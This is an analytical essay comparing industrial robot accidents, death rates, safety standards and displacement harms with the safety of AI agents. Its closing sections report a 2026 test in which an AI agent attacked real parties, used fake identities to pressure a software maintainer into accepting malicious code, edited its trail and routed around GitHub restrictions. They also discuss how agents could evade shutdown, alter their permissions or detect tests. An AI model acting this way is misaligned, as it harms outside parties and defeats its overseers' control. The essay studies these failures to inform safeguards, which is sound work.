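In a later study, *Errors in Human-Robot Interaction Accidents*, Guo, Zuo and colleagues (2024) reached different findings from a set of 262 reports, with 200 taken from the Korean study, 54 from OSHA and eight from Google searches. They looked for human and robot errors in each report and mapped which errors occurred together.

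The most common combination was inadequate lockout and a robot that couldn't detect people and stop for them. In a typical case, a worker entered a cell without cutting the power, often because the robot looked inactive, and the robot started moving again. Either lockout or a presence sensor might have prevented the injury, but a working sensor can protect even a worker who forgets lockout.

Guo and colleagues count the missing sensor as a robot error because their definition includes any departure from international robot safety standards. They can therefore record an error when a robot carried out its program perfectly but had no protective stop. Under this report's definitions, many of these errors would be integration failures. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that design and management decisions lie behind all the robot errors, but the accident reports contained too little about management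 for them to trace those decisions.

Unexpected activation or movement was another prominent robot error. It falls under deviation from "expected or programmed actions", a category that covers both erratic motion and normal restarts that surprise a worker.

*Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (2025) leaves the same ambiguity in a larger collection of 303 reports. It puts more than 60% of accidents in a group called "unexpected activation". That figure is not necessarily the share caused by erratic motion, since a colleague pressing the start button could also activate a robot unexpectedly. Sensor and signal errors became more frequent in the later accidents, and some of those may be true malfunctions.

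The Korean categories don't settle the matter either. Lee and colleagues list 35 accidents under "maloperation", a term they use for both worker mistakes and robot malfunctions. Even if all 35 were malfunctions, they would be less than 10% of the total, but robots may also have malfunctioned in some accidents they classed as unsafe behavior.

NIOSH has said that injury data systems lack detailed information on how robot accidents happen, but investigators can sometimes recover it. In what appears to be the forklift death that Layne summarizes, the worker reached under the forks to remove a strip of plastic that was interfering with the vehicle's sensors, according to Claims Journal (2019). A database could record the same death only as a person crushed by a vehicle.

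The databases support a narrower version of the claim that robots hurt people mainly through integration failures. In most of the deaths with a known task, the victim was close to a machine that could still move, and lockout would probably have protected them whether or not the machine was faulty. It is much less certain that the robots themselves usually worked properly, because many victims had entered the robot's work area to deal with a jam or a dirty sensor, so something had often gone wrong with the equipment before the fatal movement.

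### Twenty missing deaths

NIOSH (2017) announced that its researchers had identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne, who worked at the same institute, later found only 41 between 1992 and 2017. NIOSH doesn't explain in the announcement how its researchers reached 61, and Layne doesn't discuss the difference.

If all 61 deaths fit Layne's definition, the later study missed at least 20 of them, or about a third. But the earlier count may have been based on a looser definition, such as one that included people who worked with robots but died for another reason. Even specialists disagree about what a robot is, so Layne has no agreed definition to use.

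Some undercounting is likely. Layne suggests that extra search terms such as "manipulator" and "effector" might have found more deaths. Suresh and colleagues included both terms in their Ohio search, along with misspellings such as "robto".

The Ohio claims are much better for studying cuts and sprains than deaths. They include just one claim for death benefits from 2001 to 2020, whereas Layne found six robot deaths in the state between 1992 and 2017. Some of those six may have come before 2001, but the claims also leave out most very large employers, which insure themselves. At least 29 of the 41 deaths Layne found overall occurred at employers with more than 100 workers.

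### Deaths per robot

Layne's count stayed steady, with nine deaths in 1998–2002, nine in 2003–2007, seven in 2008–2012 and nine in 2013–2017. Whether robots became safer depends on how many were in use.

The usual source is the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. JARA's *Operational stock of industrial robots at year-end in selected countries*, a table from the Japan Robot Association, reproduces its figure of 234,245 robots in the United States in 2015. For an earlier year, a United Nations survey reported by the Mail & Guardian gives 103,515 in 2003. Each of these years falls near the middle of a period for which Layne gives a count:

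| | 1998–2007 | 2013–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 18 | 9 |
| Deaths per year | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Robots in use near the middle of the period | 103,515 | 234,245 |
| Deaths per year per 100,000 robots | 1.7 | 0.8 |

The rate fell by about 56%. At the earlier rate, robots would have killed about 20 people in 2013–2017 instead of nine.

That is a rough estimate, mainly because the early number of robots is uncertain. A trade association estimate in Assembly Magazine put the US total at about 144,000 around the start of 2005. If that figure replaces the one for 2003, the fall in the death rate shrinks to 39%. But IFR (2025) notes that until 2010 it had data only for North America as a whole. If the 2003 figure included some robots in Canada or Mexico, the early death rate was higher than the table shows and the fall was larger.

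The later total is also an estimate. IFR (2017) assumes that every robot runs for 12 years and then leaves service immediately, unless a country does its own survey or calculation. If American factories keep their robots longer, more robots are in use than the official total and the death rate is lower.

Chance also matters because there were so few deaths. Even if both robot totals were exact, the counts would be consistent with anything from no change in the death rate to a fall of roughly 80%.

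The true death rate could have been steady only if the missed deaths were concentrated in recent years. The keyword search would have to have missed about 11 deaths in 2013–2017 and none in the earlier decade. It more likely missed more of the early deaths, because the early descriptions were shorter and had fewer words to match.

Evidence from Japan also suggests that deaths per robot fell. Japan had ten robot deaths in the nine years to 1987, according to its labor ministry, and 23 in 2000–2009, so the annual number roughly doubled. Estimates of its robot numbers in 1982 range from 13,000 to more than 90,000, and the UN survey implies nearly 350,000 in the early 2000s. On either early estimate, the number of robots grew faster than the number of deaths.

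JARA's table lists 210,458 robots in Korea in 2015 and 300,197 in 2018, and yearly accidents there ranged from 27 to 49. Even the highest accident count and the lowest robot count give only one accident a year for every 4,300 robots, compared with one for every 45 in the Swedish survey of the 1970s. The Swedish researchers asked union branches about injuries, while the Korean ones used official records, which may omit minor harm. If Korea recorded only injuries as serious as the 15% of Ohio claims that kept a worker off the job for eight days or more, that would explain a sevenfold difference, but the rates would still differ more than tenfold.

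A steady death count therefore probably means that the risk per robot fell, but the US figures alone can't show by how much, or whether each visit to a robot became safer. If later robots broke down less often and needed half as many visits, deaths per robot could halve even if workers were just as likely to skip lockout on each visit.

### After 2017

When NIOSH released the count of 61 deaths, it expected deaths to rise as companies bought more robots and introduced collaborative and mobile ones. The most recent 20 entries under "robot" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* show little sign of a sharp increase. They run from January 2019 to February 2024 and include nine deaths, one from natural causes. The other eight amount to about 1.6 a year, the same as Layne's average for 1992–2017.

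This comparison is weak because the list doesn't include every accident, and a keyword can pick up accidents in which a robot played little part. One entry describes a worker crushed by a spot-welding robot, but another describes an employee who lost a finger while removing a tire from a rim. The number of US robots grew to 293,000 in 2019, according to the IFR, so a steady number of deaths would again mean a lower rate.

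Mobile robots are harder to assess. The IFR counts only manipulators that can move in at least three axes as industrial robots, which leaves out driverless forklifts and most other vehicles. The 41 deaths in Layne's study include seven involving mobile robots, so the US death rates above include a few deaths from machines that aren't in the robot totals. If those deaths came mostly in later years, the rate for robot arms fell further than the table suggests.

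There are now far more robots of both kinds. IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026) puts the worldwide total of industrial robots at a record 5 million in 2025. Manufacturers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots that year, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. Layne's data end in 2017, the Ohio claims end in 2020, and the severe injury data used by Sanders and colleagues end in 2022, so these three studies can't show how often the mobile and humanoid robots of 2025 and 2026 hurt people.

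## Harm from robots that accident records leave out

The 41 robot deaths in the US fatality census were all of people at work near a robot, but robots could also have affected people who never went near one. A factory that bought robots might lay off its welders, some of whom might later die of drug overdoses. A robot could also take over a task that used to injure people, and no database lists the injuries this prevents. In warehouses, robots can bring goods to workers so quickly that the workers strain themselves keeping up.

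Economists estimate the first two effects by comparing places where the number of robots grew quickly with places where it grew slowly.

### How the studies isolate the effect of robots

A simple comparison would be misleading. For example, places with many fatal accidents may buy robots to make work safer, which would make the robots look dangerous.

Most US studies follow a method that Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) used in *Robots and Jobs* to study employment and wages. They divided the country into commuting zones, which are local labor markets. The standard robot data give national totals for each industry, so researchers have to estimate each zone's exposure from the jobs it has:

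robots per 1,000 workers in a zone = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of the zone's jobs × robots per 1,000 workers in that industry)

Suppose carmakers have 40 robots per 1,000 workers. A zone with 10% of its jobs in car plants gets 4 robots per 1,000 workers from that industry, and a zone with 1% gets 0.4. Researchers often use job shares from before most robots arrived, because robots can't have changed those shares.

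Researchers next use robot adoption in Europe to predict adoption in each American zone, and ignore the rest of the variation. If carmakers in France, Italy and Sweden also bought many robots, the likely reason is that robots had become better or cheaper, not that something had changed in Michigan. The researchers then check whether injuries or deaths changed more in zones with a larger predicted increase. They compare each zone with its own past to remove lasting differences between zones, and with other zones in the same year to remove national trends.

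The method gives a wrong estimate if something else affected the same industries at the same time. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the effect of robots was distinct from the effect of imports from China and Mexico, and that the zones most exposed to robots had not followed different trends before 1990. Such checks can't rule out another change that began just as the robots arrived. The method also measures only differences between places, so it misses any effect robots had on the country as a whole.

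### Deaths where robots replaced workers

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowers the share of people with jobs by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25% to 0.5%. Using a similar method, O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022) found in *Death by Robots?* that automation between 1993 and 2007 raised overall mortality among both men and women aged 45 to 54. Overdoses, suicide, homicide and cardiovascular disease all contributed, though the pattern differed by age and sex.

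Each additional robot per 1,000 workers led to about eight more deaths per 100,000 men in that age group and four more per 100,000 women, according to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. An earlier working paper, *Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability*, attributes 12% of the rise in overdose deaths over the period to automation. It also finds larger increases in mortality in states where doctors prescribed fewer opioids, so easy access to prescription painkillers can't fully explain the increases.

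Later work supports part of this. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) covers 2005 to 2011. An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, one standard deviation in the data, raised deaths from drugs and alcohol by 10.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 13%. People also reported 15% more days of poor mental health, but there was no significant effect on suicide.

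The evidence from hospital records is more mixed. *Automation and Diverging Health Risks* (Ang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that a 10% increase in robots raised hospitalizations for opioid abuse by 3.2% among people aged 45 to 54, while hospitalizations for mental disorders fell by 3.6% among people aged 18 to 24.

The likely link is job loss. *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* compared 29 US counties exposed to a car plant closure with 83 that weren't. Before the closures, the exposed counties had lower opioid death rates and showed no sign of a different trend, but afterwards their rates rose faster. Plants close for many reasons besides robots, so this is evidence about job loss rather than automation itself.

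Gihleb and colleagues followed 6,228 people in Germany from 1994 to 2016 and found that robots had no significant effect on their mental health or life satisfaction, even though Germany had more robots per worker than the United States. They point to research showing that robots in Germany didn't cause disruptive job losses, and that retrained manufacturing workers in exposed industries were even less likely to become unemployed. In the United States, O'Brien and colleagues found that generous Medicaid and unemployment insurance reduced the effect on deaths among middle-aged men. The number of deaths therefore seems to depend heavily on what happens to people after a robot takes their job.

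Studies of China disagree on whether robots improve or harm health. One study, summarized by Healthcare Economist (2025), found that robots reduced chronic disease, while *Industrial robots and worker health in China* associates them with more chronic disease among manufacturing workers.

### Injuries that robots prevented

Gihleb and colleagues also had injury records from about 80,000 US workplaces a year, mostly in dangerous industries. The same 1.34 extra robots per 1,000 workers reduced injuries by 1.2 a year per 100 full-time workers (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 1.8), or about 16% of the average rate. Nearly all of the reduction was in manufacturing. Because this is a rate per worker, a fall in factory employment alone can't explain the drop. The researchers found no sign that injuries were already falling faster from 1996 to 2001 in the places that later gained the most robots.

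The improvement didn't clearly extend to injuries that kept people off work, for which the estimate is compatible with anything from a 6% fall to an 18% rise. Ang and colleagues found the same pattern in 33 states from 1996 to 2010. A 10% increase in robots reduced nonfatal injuries by 0.9%. Cases where the worker moved to another job or lighter duties fell the most, while cases with days away from work didn't change significantly.

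One possible reason is that robots took over repetitive lifting, which causes many strains but fewer broken bones. Another is that workers who feared for their jobs stopped reporting minor injuries. Underreporting probably isn't the full explanation, because 10% more robots reduced hospitalizations for injury by 2.4%, though these include injuries outside work.

Worker protection may matter here too. ITIF (2025), a US technology think tank, describes a study of 15 manufacturing industries in 18 European countries, in which 10% more robots per worker was associated with 1.96% fewer injuries and 0.07% fewer deaths. Social Europe's *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies* reports no significant link between robots and safety in countries with low unionization and minimal unemployment support, such as Poland and Greece.

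In the US, Ang and colleagues estimate that a 10% increase in robots raised the rate of fatal injuries at work by 1.3%, with a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 2.2%. The result depends on which other factors they adjust for, and it isn't statistically significant when they adjust only for demographics. They cite an earlier study by Li and Singleton that found no significant effect on workplace deaths. *Robots as Guardians* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that robots sharply reduced workplace deaths in China.

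If the US increase is real, few of the deaths can have involved a robot striking someone. Well over half were vehicle deaths, and there was no significant effect on machinery deaths, which would probably include most deaths from robot arms. Ang and colleagues note that a mobile robot can count as a vehicle, but the census contains only seven mobile-robot deaths in 26 years. They didn't test another possibility, that people who lost factory work took more dangerous jobs, such as driving trucks. That would raise a state's death rate even if no job in it had become more dangerous.

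### Faster work in warehouses

Amazon's robotic warehouses show how a robot can injure people without touching them. Machines there bring the shelves to employees, who would walk to them in a traditional warehouse. Employees in the robotic warehouses had to pick and scan as many as 400 items an hour, compared with about 100 in traditional ones, according to Carrier Management (2020), which drew on an investigation by the news organization Reveal.

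Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran studied more than 140 Amazon warehouses and found that robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones (Such Science, *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*). They counted an injury as severe if the worker missed work, as with a broken bone or a bad fall. Non-severe injuries were mostly sprains, strains and repetitive motion problems, which often led to lighter duties but no missed work (George Mason University, *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, 2025).

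This is almost the reverse of the factory results, where milder injuries fell and injuries that kept people off work showed no clear change. Factory robots often take over the repetitive task itself, while the warehouse robots take over the walking and leave people to do the picking at a faster pace.

The study also helps explain why Amazon and its critics have published such different figures. Reveal found that serious injuries were 50% more common at robotic warehouses from 2016 to 2019, Engadget reported. A union coalition put the gap at 54% for 2019, with 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at the robotic sites, according to OnLabor. But Reveal and the coalition counted injuries that led to lighter duties as serious, while Burtch and his co-authors class most of those injuries as non-severe. A rise in strains would make robotic warehouses look worse on the critics' measure even if fewer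 workers broke bones.

Amazon's figures for 2022, which GeekWire published, show 18% fewer lost-time injuries at robotic sites, which fits the study. They also show 15% fewer recordable injuries overall, which is harder to reconcile with it. If severe injuries fell by 40% and the others rose by 77%, the total could fall only if severe injuries were originally nearly twice as common as the others. Conditions may have changed between the study period and 2022. All the figures from Amazon and its critics also simply compare two groups of warehouses, which may differ in size, age and the goods they handle.

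### Comparing the totals with 41 deaths

The census deaths average 1.6 a year. The United States gained about one robot per 1,000 workers between 1993 and 2007. Assuming a population of 20 million men and 20 million women aged 45 to 54, the rates from *Death by Robots?* imply that displacement was causing 1,600 extra deaths a year among the men and 800 among the women by 2007. This estimate is rough because it applies differences between local areas to the whole country. Even if the true effect were only a hundredth as large, it would be 24 deaths a year, or 15 times the census average.

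Ang and colleagues put the increase in workplace deaths at 42 a year, which appears to be too low. By their estimates, the extra robots had raised the yearly death rate enough to cause 634 additional deaths in 2010 alone. They got 42 by treating the 634 as a total for the whole period and dividing it by 15 years. Given the uncertainty in their estimate, the 2010 figure could be anywhere from about 170 to 1,100.

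They divide the injuries avoided in the same way, and so do Gihleb and colleagues. The published figures are about 33,000 and 73,000 fewer injuries a year, but without the division each study implies roughly half a million fewer in its final year. Gihleb and colleagues' total is probably too high because they apply results from dangerous industries to every American worker. Even the lowest of these figures is far larger than the 1,076 robot-related claims that Suresh and colleagues found in Ohio over 20 years.

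Ang and colleagues value the avoided injuries at $1.9 billion a year and the extra workplace deaths at $262 million to $516 million, which makes robots a net benefit at work. Without the division by 15, the avoided injuries would be worth about $29 billion. But at the same value per life, 2,400 deaths from displacement would cost $15 billion to $30 billion, enough to cancel most or all of even that larger benefit. The studies therefore can't show whether robots did more harm than good to Americans' health, but accidents with robots were probably a very small part of the harm.

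### Harm without a failure

A robot can put a welder out of work even if it welds perfectly behind a good fence in a plant where every repairer uses lockout. The robot doesn't move erratically. There is also no integration failure, because the harm comes from the robot doing the job its owner bought it to do. The pace of warehouse work is closer to an integration failure, since managers choose the quota and could lower it. But the quota can injure people even when the robots and their safeguards all work as intended.

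The argument for putting ordinary failures first starts from the premise that robots have hurt people mainly through integration failures. That may be true of accidents, but if the displacement estimates are even roughly right, it is probably false of the total harm robots have done. The estimates don't support putting catastrophe first either. The deaths linked to displacement occurred one at a time over many years, without any loss of control, and ordinary social insurance seems to have prevented some of them. In Google DeepMind's scheme, the closest category to these deaths is structural risk, which its plans leave out.

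System safety could in principle cover such harm, because its analysts start by listing the losses they want to prevent. A plant's list would include a crushed worker but probably not an overdose two years after a layoff, and the plant's engineers have no control over Medicaid. To cover the overdose, someone would have to define the system as the labor market instead of the factory.

A debate limited to ordinary and catastrophic failures therefore omits harm from technology that works. Preventing either kind of failure would do little for people displaced by that technology. Retraining or unemployment insurance would help them more. Such harm is also hard to record. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, lists the injury rates at Amazon's robotic warehouses, but Reveal had internal records of injured employees at particular sites. Nobody could file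 a similar report for most of the deaths that O'Brien and colleagues estimate, because those deaths appear only as a statistical difference between places, and no one can tell which of the people who died would otherwise have lived.

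## What made robots safer and what of it carries over to AI

The risk of a fatal accident has probably fallen for each robot in use. Engineers improved the controls, put up better fences and wrote rules for working inside the fences. These measures depend on assumptions about the machine that AI systems don't always satisfy.

### What an emergency stop did in 1982

Kawaguchi and colleagues found that the effect of a robot's emergency stop in 1982 depended on the manufacturer. It might cut all the power, cut only the power to the drives or servo motors, or hold the arm still with the power on. They warned that a robot could move uncontrollably as long as it had power.

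They listed seven kinds of stop and singled out two as clearly unsafe. In one, the robot is waiting for a signal, and in the other, its program is holding it in position. In both cases the robot is in automatic mode and can start moving without anyone touching a control.

Emergency stops saved people, including a worker whom a robot was about to trap. But on a large production line people hesitated to use them, because doing so stopped everything else too. Japan had no rules for using robots safely, so companies relied on their own judgment. Kawaguchi's group concluded that manufacturers hadn't built safety into their robots and that customers had to provide it.

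Cutting a robot's power could also be dangerous. OSHA's *Guidelines for Robotics Safety* (1987) warned that the robot could drop its arm or throw whatever it was holding, and recommended brakes. In one accident on OSHA's list, an operator was troubleshooting a metal-plating robot when its emergency stop mode delayed the release of stored compressed air. When the robot went into its return mode, the arm moved suddenly and jammed the operator's thumb.

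The Robotic Industries Association's US standard, *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (1999), required an emergency stop to override every other control, stop all moving parts and remove power from the drives. It allowed the robot to brake under control before losing power, and required that resetting the button not restart the robot.

### Safeguards that work when something breaks

A stop button does not work if the circuit behind it has failed. The 1999 standard describes four grades of safety circuit. The simplest has a single channel, so one broken part can disable it. The highest grade, called "control reliable", must still stop the robot after any single component fails. This circuit also monitors itself, stops the robot when it detects a fault and keeps it stopped until someone clears the fault.

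Two channels help only if they don't fail together, so designers have to consider common-mode failures, in which one cause disables both. The ILO Encyclopaedia suggests having different teams develop the duplicate microprocessor systems, which makes it less likely that both contain the same mistake.

Other requirements deal with erratic motion directly. Manufacturers must shield and ground the electronics against interference. On most robots they must also provide for mechanical stops on the main axis that can halt the arm at full load and speed, even if the program goes wrong.

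Under OSHA's 1987 guidelines, a robot restarts only after someone closes the interlocked gate and operates a switch outside the fence. The 1999 standard adds some protection against impatient staff. It calls for gate interlocks that use a hard-to-copy key or plug and that nobody can bypass without tools.

The speed limit for programming, 250 millimeters a second, must hold even after a foreseeable malfunction. People in Sugimoto's experiment took about half a second to let go of a button. An arm moving at this limit would travel about 125 millimeters (5 inches) before it began to brake. No other device may start the robot while the pendant is in control.

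Lockout is the maintenance worker's job, but the manufacturer has to supply a power switch that the worker can lock.

Designers should first try to eliminate a hazard, then guard against it, and rely on warnings and instructions only for what remains. In the three-step version of this order that OSHA now describes, most of the responsibility falls on the manufacturer and integrator, and the employer's procedures, training and protective gear come last. In 1982, robot users had to provide most of the safety measures themselves.

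### From 15 pages to 403

The first US robot standard, ANSI's *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (1986), was 15 pages long. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, approves voluntary standards that industry committees write. The 1999 edition was 75 pages long and set minimum safety criteria that could force companies to refit existing robot cells, according to American Machinist's *The newly revised robot-safety standard now requires minimum safety criteria*.

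According to Fryman's *Robot Safety Standard to be Revised*, the 1999 edition of the American standard was the basis for updating the 1992 version of ISO 10218, the international robot safety standard. The updated standard has two parts, and ANSI dates the one on robots to 2006 and the one on installing them to 2011. The United States adopted the first part in 2007 and combined both in its own standard in 2012.

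The latest international revision of ISO 10218 came out in February 2025, according to ManufacturingTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025). The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), which absorbed the Robotic Industries Association, published the US version later that year. It has 403 pages, including a new part for employers.

The revision states requirements for safety circuits that earlier editions only implied, and A3 (2025) lists cybersecurity among the additions. It also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because the robot is only one part of what makes close work safe, and even a weak arm can be dangerous if it holds a sharp tool.

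ISO 10218-1, the part of the standard on robots, doesn't cover surgical, military or consumer robots, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. So it presumably doesn't cover a humanoid robot sold for housework.

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation includes special rules for machines that learn. It will apply from January 20, 2027, according to the testing company Intertek in *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*. The regulation covers safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions, according to the machinery safety company IBF Solutions. It also covers such systems when they are built into a machine. Manufacturers must involve an outside assessor to certify these systems, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). Four European industry associations have asked for these provisions to be postponed.

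A second law took effect on July 27, 2026. It puts the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery in the Machinery Regulation instead of the EU's AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Intertek expects the detailed requirements to come later, so manufacturers have to prepare without them. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the change concerning because workers can die if the AI protecting them fails.

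The new law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrows what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. AI that only automates a task or improves performance doesn't qualify. A robot could pick up parts using a learned policy, meaning control software produced by training instead of written step by step. If it kept a conventional stop circuit, it might avoid the strictest checks even though nobody could predict its exact path.

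### How much credit the standards deserve

Suresh and colleagues suggest that better technology and the standards and guidelines issued between 2006 and 2016 helped reduce robot claims in Ohio. The timing fits this explanation, but it would also fit almost any other gradual improvement over those years.

The 1999 edition may have mattered more, but we can't test this with the Ohio records. Manufacturers had until June 2001 to make new robots comply, and the deadline for new cells was June 2002. The Ohio data begin in 2001, so they cover almost no earlier period for comparison. It is also unclear how many companies complied. A3's *ANSI/RIA Remains Widely Accepted Standard for Safety* reports that more than 12,000 copies were in circulation by 2005, but companies that had a copy may not have followed it.

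Better hardware is a strong rival explanation. Electric robots are now by far the most common, and OSHA says they can stop faster and more safely than hydraulic or pneumatic ones. Replacing a hydraulic arm with an electric one also removes the valves that could make the arm leap, whether or not a standard requires the change. The two explanations are hard to separate because the committee that approved the 1999 edition included robot makers such as ABB and Motoman, and may have written down what good engineers were already doing.

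Claims could also have fallen because fewer people worked near robots or because workers reported fewer injuries. Suresh and colleagues note that fear of retaliation stops some workers from filing claims, but this could explain the decline only if that fear grew.

Ohio's service sector is a poor comparison for judging the effect of the standards, which focus on manufacturing. Claims in services didn't fall, but most of them came from temporary workers in factories, where the same standards applied.

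The injury records don't show how many accidents each measure prevented, so the best evidence for the safeguards is how they work. An arm with no power or stored energy, for example, can't crush anyone. The deaths that still occur fit the order of preference for safeguards. At least 24 of the 41 US victims in Layne's study died during maintenance, when safety depends heavily on people following a procedure every time.

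### What the safeguards assume

Most of the old safeguards work on a robot arm controlled by a learned policy, because it is still a physical machine. Fences can't contain language-model agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using software and have no body.

| Safeguard | Assumption | Robot with a learned policy | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence or mechanical stop | The machine's reach is limited | True of a fixed arm | True only if its access is limited |
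| Emergency stop | Stopping is safe | Usually true of an arm, less so of a walking robot | Depends on the task |
| Slow speed and enabling switch | A person can react in time | True at low speed | Often false |
| Interlocked gate | The machine won't defeat its guard | True if it controls only its own joints | Can be false |
| Lockout | People control every power source | Usually true | False if copies run elsewhere |

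An agent can reach whatever its passwords and network connections allow. Companies can restrict these, but gaps in those restrictions are harder to see than a hole in a fence. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. Mechanical stops suggest enforcing a limit outside the software it restrains. A server can refuse a request whether or not the agent cooperates, but an instruction in the agent's prompt works only if the agent follows it, so it belongs with warnings at the bottom of the order of preference.

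Stopping is also less reliably safe. A humanoid robot balancing on two legs may fall on someone if it loses power. An AI agent stopped while moving a customer database could leave half the records in the old location and half in the new one. Its developers would have to create a safe state in advance, for instance by keeping a backup and making each step reversible.

A circuit that stops a robot after a fault must first detect the fault. It can detect a broken wire when the break interrupts a signal, but an agent that misunderstands its task has no broken part to detect. Similarly, a camera system trained to recognize people could miss a crouching worker while all its components worked, which is a good reason for the EU to treat learned safety functions differently.

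When one AI model monitors another, both may fail in the same way, which is called common-mode failure. Two copies of the same model are likely to make many of the same mistakes. The ILO Encyclopaedia's advice to use separate teams also applies to AI, although models from different developers may still share weaknesses if they were trained on similar data.

OSHA describes a robot's movement as predictable if its surroundings and the object it handles stay the same. Learned policies are useful where these vary, so watching one run of a task may do little to help people predict the next. The speed limit still helps because it doesn't require anyone to predict the robot's path.

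For AI agents, the nearest equivalent to a robot's speed limit is a cap on actions per minute or a delay before irreversible actions. Carlucci and colleagues describe how an agent could do harm while its overseers were still deciding whether to stop it. Asking a person to approve every action is a weaker safeguard than an enabling switch, because the programmer holding the switch stands beside the robot arm and has a strong reason to watch it.

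The 1999 standard addresses people tampering with interlocks, but it didn't need to address tampering by the robot itself. An agent with access to its own permission settings might change them. Some models also detect when they are being tested, as Bengio and colleagues noted, so passing a test is weaker evidence of safety for an agent than for a gate. A robot whose policy only moves its joints doesn't raise these problems, but one that takes orders from a language model with network access might.

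Lockout is attractive for misaligned AI because it works whatever the machine is trying to do. But it requires control of every power source, and a copy of a model on someone else's computer would keep running. Scheduled jobs and code that an agent has already installed are the equivalent of stored energy, because they can continue after the agent stops. A lockout procedure for agents would have to cancel those jobs, withdraw the agent's passwords and check that nothing was still running.

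OSHA suggests monitoring the checksums of a robot's safety settings, which are short codes that change if the settings do. This modest measure carries over to AI almost unchanged, since a company could monitor an agent's permissions the same way and catch exceptions that staff had granted and forgotten.

### Did early fixes change the pattern of accidents?

Ordinary failures may dominate recent robot records partly because engineers dealt with erratic motion early. In the Japanese survey published in 1983, malfunctions played a part in four of 11 accidents. In the Korean data for 2009 to 2019, the category that includes malfunctions accounts for 35 of 369. These figures are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it, because definitions differ and some Korean malfunctions may be in other categories.

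Fences complicate the explanation because they protect people from an erratic arm as well as from one following its program. A factory could therefore reduce injuries from malfunctions without repairing anything. This supports the claim that ordinary precautions can also limit more unusual failures, at least for machines that don't try to get around those precautions.

People who would put catastrophic failures first can fairly argue that a danger may look small because of past work to control it. But the engineers who worked on erratic robot motion had many failures to learn from, including a dozen or more incidents a year at one car plant, so their work is a poor precedent for preventing a catastrophe that has never happened.

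Kawaguchi and colleagues did look further ahead, to intelligent robots that they expected to move in ways people couldn't predict at all. They thought such robots would have to detect people approaching and act safely, instead of leaving all the caution to humans.

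## Whether recent AI failures resemble robot accidents

In 2026, AI agents under test attacked several real companies and a public software project. The organizations involved published detailed accounts, so we can ask the same four questions about an AI agent as about a robot: what it was connected to, which safeguards were off or missing, whether it did as instructed, and whether it worked around a restriction. In the reflector accident, a sensor signal could restart the robot, nobody had locked out the power, and the arm followed its program and did not work around any restriction.

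### A cyber test with the internet on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it asked AI agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, and ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

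In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project. The agent created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

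AISI had connected the agents to the open internet so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Nobody was watching the runs live. The institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network on July 28, three days after the first of these actions.

The agent was pursuing the goal AISI had set. AISI hadn't told it to leave real people alone, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, the sealed environment that separated it from AISI's other systems. But Mythos 5 used the anonymity network to get around some restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the software project.

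The exercise was also flawed, because in a number of runs a badly configured prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within its intended scope. An apparently impossible task may give an agent a reason to go outside that scope, just as a jammed part gives a repairer a reason to enter a robot cell. AISI doesn't think the prompt fully explains what happened, because an agent sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

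### Why the open connection wasn't enough

All 122 runs took place with internet access and with the filters off, but AISI found no action of this kind in 112 of them. By the count in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in 34 of its 43 runs. Internet access alone therefore can't explain the attack, but without it the agent could not have reached the maintainer, however it behaved.

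The 1984 death at the Michigan die-casting plant also required both a gap in the barrier and a man who went inside. The robot was running its program when the man did something unexpected. In AISI's test, the machine did something the staff hadn't anticipated, in a setup that was common practice.

Fixing either cause would have prevented the attack. An evaluator can cut a network connection in an afternoon, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee a model's behavior. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) therefore says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

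### Giving the machine the missing information

A sensor that detected people would have given the robot at the reflector the information it lacked. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with the model in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Investigators of robot accidents can't do this experiment, because they can't repeat a fatal accident with one detail changed.

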